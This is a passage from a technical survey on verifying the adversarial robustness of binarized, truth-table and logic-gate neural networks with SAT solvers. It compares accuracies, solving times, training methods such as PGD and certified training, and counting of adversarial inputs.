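*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) compared nine-input filters with EEV's conv-large networks. It used EEV's rounding steps and training setup, but reduced the rounded inputs to single bits. The table adds Jia and Rinard's reported conv-small results. Times are average seconds per image, including the time to build the formula.

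| Dataset and ε | Verifiable accuracy, Truth Table Net | Verifiable accuracy, conv-small | Verifiable accuracy, conv-large | Time, Truth Table Net | Time, conv-small | Time, conv-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.12% | 89.29% | 91.68% | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.112 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.24% | 66.42% | 77.59% | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.118 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 32.32% | 26.13% | 30.49% | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.175 |
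| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.08% | 18.93% | 22.55% | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.178 |

Truth Table Net has the highest verifiable accuracy at the smaller ε for each dataset, but conv-large has the highest at the larger ε, by 11 points on MNIST. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may do worse against larger input changes and suggest training them specifically for robustness.

They also conclude that their networks are faster to verify than BNNs in every case, but conv-small is faster in three of the four. The two groups used different computers, and EEV spends most of its time building the formula. For conv-large on MNIST at ε = 0.3, solving takes only 0.004 of the 0.118 seconds. The total times are therefore weak evidence of which formulas are easier to solve.

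Truth Table Net's fast verification does not depend on a solver built for BNNs. Benamira and colleagues ran nine general-purpose solvers on their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, and the mean time ranged from 0.0008 to 0.0033 seconds. By comparison, MiniSat needed 0.242 seconds for EEV's conv-large network, even with low thresholds. The fastest of the nine, MiniCard, handles cardinality constraints directly, which may help with the counts in the output layer.

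The verifiable accuracy figures should be treated with some caution because they changed between papers. In 2022, Benamira and colleagues reported 97.12% and 86.24% on MNIST. The 2024 paper's MNIST figures are exactly 2 and 20 points lower, and its CIFAR-10 figures are each exactly 2 points lower, although natural accuracy did not change. The 2024 paper does not mention the difference. With its figures, the 2022 claim to outperform all BNNs in verifiable accuracy no longer holds at the larger ε.

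### Logic gate networks

Logic gate networks, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, give each unit only two inputs. Each gate's connections to the previous layer are chosen at random before training and stay fixed. Training only determines which of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs each gate computes.

To make this choice by gradient descent, training lets signals take any value between 0 and 1 and replaces each Boolean function with a smooth version. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, and OR becomes a + b − ab. Each gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions. When training ends, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight.

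Each gate converts directly to CNF with at most four clauses, one to fix the output for each combination of its two inputs. The last layer has a block of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most true outputs. As in Truth Table Net, the formula needs to encode counting only to compare the classes.

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used SAT to check logic gate networks on tables of personal data, with tasks such as predicting income or credit risk. They split numerical features into at most 20 ranges and thermometer-encoded them. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and they trained five networks for each size and dataset.

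The group verified global properties, which cover every pair of similar inputs rather than only inputs near one test input, so the formula contains two copies of the network. Confidence is the winning class's share of all true outputs, so a winning class with 90 of the 150 true outputs has a confidence of 0.6. A network is globally fair above a confidence κ if changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, never changes a prediction made with confidence above κ. Global robustness is similar, but the changes are small ones to the numerical features. The group searched for the lowest κ at which the solver could prove each property.

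With an eight-hour limit, the solver completed the fairness search for gender and ethnicity at every network size on four of the five datasets. The exception was German Credit, which has 16 features, more than any of the others. Each query on its 50-gate example took under ten seconds, but the solver finished on almost no network with more than 100 gates per layer. For gender, it finished on one network with 150 gates per layer and on none of the larger ones. Kresse and colleagues suspect that larger input encodings slow the solver, and that more classes speed it up because confidence then takes fewer distinct values.

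On the Adult income-prediction dataset, adding gates to the output layer increased verification time substantially, while adding them to earlier layers increased it only slightly. But the larger output layer improved accuracy more, to 83.4% compared with 82.6%.

Some of the robustness guarantees covered no inputs. On the Adult dataset, when each numerical feature could move by four or five ranges, the solver found a confidence threshold κ, but no input's prediction reached it.

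Kresse and colleagues did not test BNNs. They found that their networks were about as accurate as the real-valued ones in two earlier studies, or more so, except for a few of the smallest. Their solving times cannot be compared with EEV's because they are for global properties, which cover all possible inputs and involve two copies of the network.

### Gains and losses compared with sparse BNNs

Limiting a unit's inputs bounds the size of its formula before training begins, with no penalty to tune. In conv-large, cardinality bound decay lowered the thresholds, but neurons still had about 200 inputs on average. A logic gate has two inputs, and the filters in the Truth Table Net comparison have at most nine. The formula for the whole network may still be large, because accurate networks may need many units. Benamira and colleagues note that users of Truth Table Net cannot set the final number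 of gates in advance.

Their results for networks that can be written entirely as Boolean circuits show how quickly the number of gates grows on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Test accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gate network, small | 51.27% | 48,000 |
| Logic gate network, largest | 62.14% | 5.12 million |
| Truth Table Net, up to 6 inputs per filter | 50.10% | 565,000 |
| Truth Table Net, up to 12 inputs per filter | 70.75% | 189 million |

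For comparison, the undefended conv-large BNN with BinMask and cardinality bound decay was 63.18% accurate, and MiniSatCS took 1.4 seconds per image on average at ε = 2/255. The last network in the table is more accurate, but Benamira and colleagues don't report solving times for it. The Truth Table Nets they verified on CIFAR-10 were 49.23% and 31.13% accurate on unaltered images, but these had been trained for robustness, which usually lowers that accuracy.

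Filters with more inputs improve accuracy, but each added input doubles the size of the filter's table, which has nearly 17 million rows at 24 inputs. In another set of CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy rose from 77.5% with 4 inputs per filter to 86.0% with 16 and 89.1% with 24. On ImageNet, Truth Table Net reached 41.6% with 16 inputs. The original BNNs reached 27.9%, and newer BNNs reach about 70% to 75%. These more accurate Truth Table Nets begin with a convolutional layer that has floating-point weights, so a small table cannot represent the whole network.

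Both designs also restrict which inputs a unit can combine. Each gate in a logic gate network is limited to a random pair of inputs, whereas BinMask starts with every connection and learns which to keep. A filter in Truth Table Net receives only its own group of channels, and in the networks used for verification, each bit that reaches the output layer depends on a patch of at most 7 × 7 pixels. Only the output layer combines information from the whole image, and it does so by counting, which these designs remove from the hidden layers.

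## Training for robustness that the verifier confirms

A solver can quickly solve an easy formula, but the answer may be that the network is not robust. Jia and Rinard trained five undefended networks for CIFAR-10 and tested each on 40 images at ε = 2/255. MiniSatCS did not prove any of the networks robust on any image. For the BinMask version of conv-small, it found a harmful change to every sampled image that the network had classified correctly, taking only three milliseconds per image.

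Undefended networks can do better on MNIST. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved that conv-large, trained with BinMask and cardinality bound decay, was robust on 70% of the images. Rounding the black background probably helps. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such background, so the network has to learn to withstand changes to the input.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights that minimize the average, over the training images, of

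max L(x + τ, ℓ) over all perturbations τ within ε,

where L is the training error and ℓ is the correct label. Finding the true maximum at every training step would take too long. The program instead runs PGD on each image and trains on the result. One step of PGD is

x ← clip(x + δ·sign(g)),

where g is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, δ is the step size, and "clip" brings each pixel back within ε of its original value. Only the sign of each entry of g matters, and a pixel whose gradient is zero does not move.

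The error PGD finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error, as *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) points out. If the attack is weak, training can reduce this bound while other images within ε still cause much larger errors.

Jia and Rinard made the attack stronger gradually. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), raising ε from 0 to its final value over the first 100 and the number of PGD steps from 0 to 10 over the first 50. They used 100 steps to measure PGD accuracy on test images.

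### How the attack fails on a BNN

PGD needs a substitute gradient for the sign function. Under the cut-off rule of Courbariaux and colleagues, a neuron passes the gradient back only if r, the input to its sign function, is between −1 and 1. Suppose r is 1.5, and changing several pixels together would make it negative and switch the neuron's output. The substitute gradient at 1.5 is zero, so the neuron gives PGD no information about which pixels to change.

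Adversarial training can make this worse. The training error falls when the network becomes robust, but it can also fall when values of r move outside the range where the attack has a gradient. Using this rule, Jia and Rinard obtained networks with high PGD accuracy but low verifiable accuracy.

Other researchers had seen similar failures. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, warned that some binarized networks seem secure only because their gradients are masked, although they also found real robustness against some attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, measured the effect of this masking on CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of networks without adversarial training under ordinary PGD and under Gupta and Ajanthan's corrected version.

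| Network | Ordinary PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, real-valued | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% |

The correction multiplies all class scores by one positive constant before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. This does not change the predicted class. When the network is extremely confident, the probabilities are almost exactly 0 and 1 and the gradient vanishes, but scaling the scores down restores it. There were signs of a problem even without the correction. More PGD steps did not make the attack stronger, and images altered to fool a real-valued network fooled the binarized one more often than a direct attack did.

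The correction mattered much less for adversarially trained networks. In one, it lowered PGD accuracy only from 41.34% to 40.67%. But these networks had binary weights and real-valued activations, so they lacked the sign functions that cause the problem in a full BNN. Gupta and Ajanthan also had no exact verifier to count the harmful changes that their corrected attack still missed.

### Three rules for the gradient

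Jia and Rinard changed the substitute gradient itself. They compared three rules, where g is now the gradient arriving at the output of a sign function and r is the function's input:

- hard tanh: pass g if |r| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise;
- tanh: pass (1 − tanh² r)·g;
- adaptive gradient cancelling: pass (1 − tanh²(αr))·g.

The first is the cut-off rule. The other two are the slopes of smooth curves, so they never block the gradient completely. The table gives the share of the gradient that each rule passes for three values of r.

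| r | Hard tanh | Tanh (α = 1) | α = 0.6 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.712 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.487 | 0.757 | 0.018 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.487 | 0.0005 |

The overall size of the gradient does not affect PGD, so α changes the attack by changing how much each neuron counts relative to the others. A high α concentrates the attack on neurons that are close to switching. When α is low, distant neurons count almost as much, and the rule approaches the plain straight-through estimator.

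On a conv-small network, replacing hard tanh with tanh in the attack raised the attack's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%. A single α may not suit a network throughout training, so the program chooses a new one at the start of each epoch. It tries seven values from 0.6 to 3.0 on 5,120 training images in 40 batches and keeps the one that makes PGD succeed most often. All neurons share this α. Jia and Rinard reason that a stronger attack indicates better gradients, and they use the same rule to update the weights.

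### Adversarial examples from the verifier

Even the strongest of these attacks misses some harmful changes, so in the last ten epochs of training conv-large, Jia and Rinard ran MiniSatCS on the training images where PGD had found none. When the solver finds a harmful change, the altered image becomes a training example. A proof that there is none shows that the network is already robust on the original image.

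This step is practical only because the networks are already easy to verify. Building and solving a query for conv-large on CIFAR-10 takes about 0.18 seconds. If PGD fails on a quarter of the 50,000 training images, checking those images takes about 40 minutes of processor time per epoch. Without low thresholds, a single image could take an hour.

PGD searches for a large error, while the solver stops at the first image that the network misclassifies, even if only by a small margin. The network may therefore learn less from each of the solver's images, but PGD could not have reached them by following the gradient.

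### Results on CIFAR-10

Jia and Rinard trained conv-large four times at ε = 8/255, changing only how they generated adversarial examples and passed gradients. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of images surviving PGD for which an adversarial perturbation still exists.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
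| Hard tanh | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 51% |
| Tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 41% |
| Adaptive | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 19% |
| Adaptive + verifier | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 15% |

Verifiable accuracy doubled from the first network to the last, with almost no loss of natural accuracy. PGD accuracy hardly reflects this improvement. Switching from tanh to the adaptive rule raised verifiable accuracy by 5.4 points but slightly lowered PGD accuracy.

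The PGD figures are not strictly comparable, because the attack on each network used the gradient rule from that network's own training. Part of the drop in the last column may come from a better attack at test time. Verifiable accuracy does not depend on any attack, so it is the fairer measure.

The verifier's examples added 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the corresponding figures appear to be 72.48% without them and 77.59% with them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the gain. The last two CIFAR-10 networks also differed in sparsity (90% and 98%).

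Jia (2021), in *Towards Reliable AI via Efficient Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, calls this the first technique for training robust BNNs and writes that earlier methods do not produce them. That is slightly too strong, since the hard tanh network was robust on 11% of the test images. The results also depend on the architecture. When Benamira and colleagues applied the published training settings to a BNN with the same layout as one of their own networks, the BNN reached only 49.53% verifiable accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

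Combining networks can add robustness without further training. Jia and Rinard joined conv-small and conv-large into a pair that rejects an MNIST image unless both networks agree on its class. An attacker then has to make both give the same wrong answer. At ε = 0.3, this was possible for 17.21% of the images, compared with 22.41% for conv-large alone. Solving took 0.003 seconds on average. However, natural accuracy fell from 96.36% to 93.32%, and an attacker can still force the pair to reject an image.

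### Training with a larger ε than the attacker's

Training a network against larger input changes than it will face can raise its verifiable accuracy. The table compares networks attacked and verified at the smaller ε for each dataset (0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10).

| Network | Training ε | Natural accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-small, MNIST | 0.1 | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% |
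| conv-small, MNIST | 0.3 | 94.31% | 91.74% | 90.24% |
| conv-large, MNIST | 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% |
| conv-large, MNIST | 0.3 | 96.36% | 94.82% | 93.71% |
| conv-small, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% |
| conv-small, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 37.75% | 33.88% | 32.18% |
| conv-large, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% |
| conv-large, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.00% | 32.45% | 31.20% |

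Stronger training raised verifiable accuracy in all four pairs and lowered PGD accuracy in three. In those three pairs, choosing the network with the higher PGD accuracy would have meant choosing the less robust one. On CIFAR-10, stronger training also lowered natural accuracy by 9 to 12 points.

These figures also narrow the lead that Benamira and colleagues reported for Truth Table Net at small ε. On CIFAR-10, conv-small trained at 8/255 comes within 0.14 points of Truth Table Net's verifiable accuracy, although conv-small's natural accuracy is 11 points lower. Truth Table Net might also improve with stronger training.

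### Why robust networks may be faster to verify

Training at the larger ε also shortened solving times. The table gives the mean solving time when verifying at the larger ε for each dataset (0.3 and 8/255), with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Each cell gives the time for the network trained at the smaller ε, then for the one trained at the larger ε.

| Network | Mean solving time (s) | Verifiable accuracy | Sparsity |
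|---|---|---|---|
| conv-small, MNIST | 0.0713 → 0.0006 | 25.45% → 66.42% | 90% → 94% |
| conv-large, MNIST | 0.1269 → 0.0039 | 40.14% → 77.59% | 91% → 87% |
| conv-small, CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 → 0.0014 | 2.39% → 18.93% | 94% → 96% |
| conv-large, CIFAR-10 | 0.0141 → 0.0090 | 4.98% → 22.55% | 85% → 98% |

On MNIST, verification became about 120 times faster for conv-small and about 33 times faster for conv-large. On CIFAR-10, it didn't become even twice as fast for either network. The gain on MNIST disappears for conv-small at ε = 0.1, where both versions take 0.0004 seconds. If we include the time to build the formula, the 120-fold speedup shrinks to sixfold, with the total time falling from 0.0876 to 0.0146 seconds.

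A few hard images may account for most of the slower mean times. On conv-small, one of the 10,000 images reached the time limit, and it alone accounts for about a sixth of the 0.0713-second mean.

Jia and Rinard offer two explanations but test neither. The first is that a robust network reacts less to changes in its input, so the solver can learn simpler clauses about how the network's neurons are related. The second is that stronger adversarial training usually makes the weights sparser.

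Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation. Conv-large on MNIST became much faster to verify while becoming less sparse, and conv-large on CIFAR-10 lost most of its remaining weights but became only modestly faster. A higher share of easy counterexamples cannot explain the results either, because the faster networks are more robust and so require more proofs of robustness. The first explanation fits better, and recording the length of the learned clauses would test it directly.

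Another possibility is that the hardest images are those on which a network is barely robust or barely vulnerable. Kresse and colleagues saw a similar pattern in logic gate networks, where queries took longer as the confidence threshold approached the lowest value at which the property held. Robust training might leave fewer such images.

### Certified training of quantized networks

Certified training avoids relying on weak attacks by minimizing an upper bound on the worst-case error. This bound usually comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries an interval for each value through the network, as the stability term does. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. However, IBP bounds can be loose. In an example from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*,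 one value must stay negative for the network to be robust. It never exceeds −0.3, but IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6, so the proof fails.

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to networks with 8-bit weights and activations. The program computes the interval for a neuron's weighted sum, then rounds both ends and clips them to the range the integers can represent. A straight-through estimator carries gradients past the rounding. For each wrong class, the training error is the amount by which that class's highest possible score exceeds the correct class's lowest possible score, or zero if it does not. If the error is zero for every wrong class, the network is provably robust on that image.

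Their verifier is exact. If the bounds do not settle a query, it runs PGD, and if PGD finds no counterexample, it splits the widest input interval in two and tries again. The splitting must end because there are finitely many integer inputs. In practice it helped little. At ε = 4 grey levels on Fashion-MNIST, it reduced the share of undecided images from 19.23% to 18.51% within a 20-second limit.

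At that ε, certified accuracy was 95.6% on MNIST and 59.8% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 53% and 36% for the best earlier method for such networks. But EEV's MNIST tests allow changes of at least 25 grey levels, so they are far harder. CIFAR-10 offers a closer comparison:

| Network | Natural accuracy | ε in grey levels | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, stronger weight decay | 30.0% | 4 | 22.4% |
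| 8-bit, weaker weight decay | 39.6% | 4 | 20.6% |
| EEV conv-small, trained at 8/255 | 37.75% | 5 | 24.82% |
| EEV conv-large, trained at 8/255 | 35.00% | 5 | 26.39% |

The BNNs have higher proved robustness than the 8-bit networks, even against slightly larger changes and with only one bit instead of eight. However, the architectures differ, and EEV also rounds its inputs to 17 levels. The 8-bit figures may be underestimates if they come from the bounds alone.

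With still weaker weight decay, the 8-bit network reached 83.1% natural accuracy but 0% certified accuracy. Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to intervals so wide that both ends hit the limits of the integer range, where the gradient is zero. Larger networks failed the same way. The researchers suggest letting the range adapt to the intervals during training.

A BNN would probably suffer more from this problem, because the bounds on an unstable neuron's output are the only two values it can take. Narodytska and colleagues trained a BNN through such bounds with their stability term, using hard tanh for the gradients, but the stability term ignores the correct class. Replacing it with the class-based error of Lechner and colleagues would give a certified training method for BNNs, and MiniSatCS could measure how much of the resulting robustness the bounds fail to prove.

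## Speedups measured and accuracy given up

Jia and Rinard measured the combined effect of their solver and training methods by comparing EEV with an exact verifier for real-valued networks. EEV was 338 to 2,441 times faster per image. Its networks had lower natural accuracy in every test and lower verifiable accuracy in most. Better training methods for real-valued networks have made the difference in accuracy on CIFAR-10 far larger than it was in 2020.

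### EEV and real-valued networks

The baseline comes from Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the stability term for ReLU networks. Jia and Rinard binarized the same two architectures, conv-small and conv-large, and used the same perturbation bounds and 120-second solving limit. EEV solves its formulas with MiniSatCS, while Xiao and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, which are systems of linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers.

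Build time is the time it takes to turn the network and one image into a formula. All times are averages per image, in seconds.

| MNIST | Build | Solve | Total | Natural accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, BNN, conv-small | 0.0158 | 0.0004 | 0.0162 | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% | 0 |
| ε = 0.1, BNN, conv-large | 0.1090 | 0.0025 | 0.1115 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 0 |
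| ε = 0.1, real-valued, conv-small | 4.98 | 0.49 | 5.47 | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.05% |
| ε = 0.1, real-valued, conv-large | 156.74 | 0.27 | 157.01 | 98.95% | 96.58% | 95.60% | 0 |
| ε = 0.3, BNN, conv-small | 0.0140 | 0.0006 | 0.0146 | 94.31% | 80.70% | 66.42% | 0 |
| ε = 0.3, BNN, conv-large | 0.1140 | 0.0039 | 0.1179 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 0 |
| ε = 0.3, real-valued, conv-small | 4.34 | 2.78 | 7.12 | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% | 1.02% |
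| ε = 0.3, real-valued, conv-large | 166.39 | 37.45 | 203.84 | 97.54% | 93.25% | 59.60% | 24.1% |

| CIFAR-10 | Build | Solve | Total | Natural accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255, BNN, conv-small | 0.0258 | 0.0013 | 0.0271 | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% | 0 |
| ε = 2/255, BNN, conv-large | 0.1653 | 0.0097 | 0.1750 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 0 |
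| ε = 2/255, real-valued, conv-small | 52.58 | 13.50 | 66.08 | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 1.86% |
| ε = 2/255, real-valued, conv-large | 335.97 | 29.88 | 365.85 | 61.41% | 50.61% | 41.40% | 9.6% |
| ε = 8/255, BNN, conv-small | 0.0313 | 0.0014 | 0.0327 | 37.75% | 24.60% | 18.93% | 0 |
| ε = 8/255, BNN, conv-large | 0.1691 | 0.0090 | 0.1781 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 0 |
| ε = 8/255, real-valued, conv-small | 38.34 | 22.33 | 60.67 | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 2.47% |
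| ε = 8/255, real-valued, conv-large | 401.72 | 20.14 | 421.86 | 42.81% | 28.69% | 19.80% | 5.4% |

The two headline speedups are ratios of total time. Both come from the conv-small network, the lower on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and the higher on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Solving alone was 109 to 15,897 times faster.

Building the formula takes 94% to 98% of EEV's total time and 61% to almost 100% of the baseline's, so the headline speedup mostly reflects the difference in build time. The baseline, which verifies real-valued networks, solves linear programs for every image to find bounds for the ReLUs. It could use interval arithmetic instead, which is quicker but leaves Gurobi with a harder problem. EEV computes no such bounds, and it could cut its build time further by reusing the network's encoding across images.

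Xiao and colleagues had already trained their networks to be easy to verify. With adversarial training alone, their conv-small network for MNIST took 651 seconds to build and 2,970 to solve at ε = 0.1. Adding an L1 penalty, pruning and the stability term cut these times to 4.98 and 0.49 seconds, while natural accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.68%. EEV's speedup is measured against networks that were already thousands of times faster to solve than those given only adversarial training.

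### The accuracy given up

Of the eight pairs of networks with the same architecture and ε, the BNN has higher verifiable accuracy in two, is behind by up to about five percentage points in three, and is behind by 11 to 20 points in the other three. Jia and Rinard are therefore generous in describing EEV's verifiable accuracy as comparable in most cases.

Timeouts also lower the baseline's verifiable accuracy, because an image counts only if the verifier finishes the proof. The next table therefore gives a range for each real-valued network. The lower figure is the share of images proved robust, and the upper figure adds those on which the verifier timed out. EEV had no timeouts in these tests, so its figures are exact.

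| Dataset and ε | Best BNN | Real-valued, conv-small | Real-valued, conv-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.68% | 94.33–94.38% | 95.60% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.59% | 80.68–81.70% | 59.60–83.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 30.49% | 45.93–47.79% | 41.40–51.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.55% | 20.27–22.74% | 19.80–25.20% |

The BNN's lead on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 may not be real, since its 22.55% lies within the range of both real-valued networks. Its natural accuracy was also 5 to 8 points lower than theirs. Similarly, conv-large leads by 18 points on MNIST at ε = 0.3 but could fall behind if the real-valued verifier had more time.

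The loss is clearest on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the best BNN is 15 points below the real-valued network in verifiable accuracy and 14 points below it in natural accuracy. Training the BNN at the larger bound narrows the gap in verifiable accuracy by less than two points and widens the gap in natural accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the gap in verifiable accuracy is only four points, but almost twice as many images lack a robustness proof with the BNN (8.3% compared with 4.4%).

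Certified training was another alternative at the time, alongside exact verification. Xiao and colleagues quote 2018 results for it. A method by Wong and colleagues certified 53.89% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, and one by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev certified 35.20% of a sample of 500 images at an ε slightly below 8/255. Both figures are well above the exact results in the table.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

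Jia and Rinard took the baseline's times from its published paper instead of rerunning it. Xiao and colleagues ran Gurobi on eight cores of 2.2 GHz Intel Xeon processors, while Jia and Rinard used a 24-core AMD processor. A better machine might explain a speedup of a few times, but hardly one of 338 times. Both groups have released their code, so others could time the two systems on the same computer.

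The time limit makes the baseline look faster than it is, because each timeout counts as 120 seconds even though the query would have taken longer. For conv-large on MNIST at ε = 0.3, timeouts account for about 29 seconds of the baseline's 37.45-second average solve time, so EEV's actual solving speedup is larger than reported.

Xiao and colleagues verified their conv-large networks on only the first 1,000 test images because of long build times, while EEV covered all 10,000. With 1,000 images, a verifiable accuracy near 20% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The BNN's lead over the real-valued conv-large network at ε = 8/255 is 2.75 points, only slightly more than that margin.

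All of EEV's results come from a single training run per setting, which Jia and Rinard attribute to limited computing resources. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained real-valued CIFAR-10 networks six times per setting, and the reported confidence intervals imply that certified accuracy typically varied by about half a point between runs. If BNNs vary by a similar amount, chance cannot explain the 15-point gap at ε = 2/255. But BNN training may be noisier, so differences of two or three points remain uncertain.

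Part of EEV's advantage may also come from its coarse inputs instead of from binarization.

### How much comes from the solver and how much from training

Jia and Rinard tested combinations of training methods and solvers on 40 images each. For undefended conv-large networks on MNIST, adding cardinality bound decay to BinMask cut MiniSatCS's mean solving time by a factor of at least 3,900, from 2,595 seconds, with 70% timeouts, to 0.664 seconds. Unmodified MiniSat took 226 seconds on the network trained with cardinality bound decay, so MiniSatCS's native handling of neuron constraints contributed another factor of about 340.

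These two factors cannot simply be multiplied, because the effect of the solver depends on the network. Jia and Rinard report all four combinations for the adversarially trained conv-large networks on CIFAR-10, using RoundingSat as the alternative solver:

| Training | MiniSatCS, mean | RoundingSat, mean | MiniSatCS, median | RoundingSat, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinMask | 206 s | 301 s | 0.052 s | 0.546 s |
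| BinMask + CBD | 0.009 s | 0.218 s | 0.011 s | 0.126 s |

Training accounted for nearly all of the speedup in mean time. It made MiniSatCS about 23,000 times faster and RoundingSat about 1,400 times faster, while switching solvers gained a factor of 1.5 on the harder network and 24 on the easier one. In median time, switching to the better solver gained more than training did, a factor of about 11 compared with between four and five.

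The difference comes from a few very hard images. Without the threshold penalty, two of the 40 images reached MiniSatCS's one-hour limit, and they account for 180 seconds of its 206-second mean. Training with the penalty removed these timeouts, while the better solver mainly shortened the typical query. Training therefore helps more than the solver when every image needs an answer, but less when a few can be left undecided.

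For undefended conv-small networks on CIFAR-10, MiniSatCS was on average over 1,200 times faster than MiniSat, with either ternary or BinMask weights. Replacing ternary weights with BinMask gave a much smaller speedup with either solver.

One reviewer of Jia and Rinard's paper suggested a simpler change to the older solvers, asking whether they could get much of the benefit of native counting if they branched on the variables of one neuron constraint in order instead of jumping between constraints. The published experiments do not test this.

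### Gains for other solvers

Networks trained for MiniSatCS are also easier to verify with solvers that work quite differently. The table gives mean solving times in seconds before and after three changes in training.

| Network | Change in training | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-small, CIFAR-10, undefended | ternary → BinMask | 0.267 → 0.003 | 0.361 → 0.081 | 412 → 0.590 | 327 → 3.981 |
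| conv-large, MNIST, adversarial | ternary + CBD → BinMask + CBD | 0.034 → 0.005 | 2.941 → 0.088 | 2.093 → 0.530 | 174 → 0.242 |
| conv-large, CIFAR-10, adversarial | BinMask → BinMask + CBD | 206 → 0.009 | 301 → 0.218 | over 3,600 → 0.768 | out of memory → 0.224 |

Every change sped up every solver, but by very different amounts. In the second row, MiniSat became about 700 times faster and MiniSatCS about seven times faster. The ternary network in that row still had thresholds as high as 73, which enlarge MiniSat's clause encoding but not the constraints that MiniSatCS reads directly.

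The choice of solver can matter little after the best training. MiniSat took about a quarter of a second on the adversarially trained conv-large networks, while EEV takes 0.11 to 0.17 seconds just to build the formula. This does not hold for every network, since MiniSat took 226 seconds on the undefended MNIST network.

The benefit is not limited to SAT solvers, since sparse training also helped CPLEX in the experiments of Narodytska and colleagues.

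### The earlier claim of a 10- to 20-fold speedup

Narodytska and colleagues claim a speedup of 10 to 20 times for both verification and counting over earlier studies, including their own 2018 paper. They did not compare against dense networks of the same design because they had no solving times for them. They do not list the old and new times side by side, so readers cannot recalculate the factor.

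The networks in that comparison differ in size, sparsity and input format. Narodytska and colleagues describe theirs as 3 to 10 times bigger than the earlier ones, but they count all 623,000 weights of the dense design. Only 20,000 to 41,000 of those weights were nonzero after sparse training, while the earlier networks had roughly 50,000 to 200,000 weights, all nonzero. The new networks also had more neurons and took one-bit inputs.

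The study's one controlled measurement of speed is the 3- to 6-fold gain from the stability term.

### Counting adversarial inputs

A SAT formula also makes it possible to estimate how many of the allowed inputs the network misclassifies, a question most verifiers for real-valued networks do not address. Narodytska and colleagues did this with the approximate counter ApproxMC3. As Yang and colleagues describe it, such a counter adds random parity constraints, each of which requires an odd or an even number of randomly chosen variables to be true. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. When few enough are left, a solver lists them all. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n·2ᵐ. For example, 30 solutions remaining after 12 constraints give an estimate of 30 × 4,096 = 122,880.

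With the default settings that Yang and colleagues used, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability.

Narodytska and colleagues counted adversarial inputs at ε = 5 grey levels, with a time limit of 600 seconds. They used only images known to have at least one such input. The ranges below cover their four kinds of sparse network.

| Dataset | Images counted within 600 seconds | Average share of inputs that are adversarial |
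|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70–100% | 0.04–0.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87–98% | 0.04–0.07 |
| MNIST with backgrounds | 93–98% | 0.16–0.17 |

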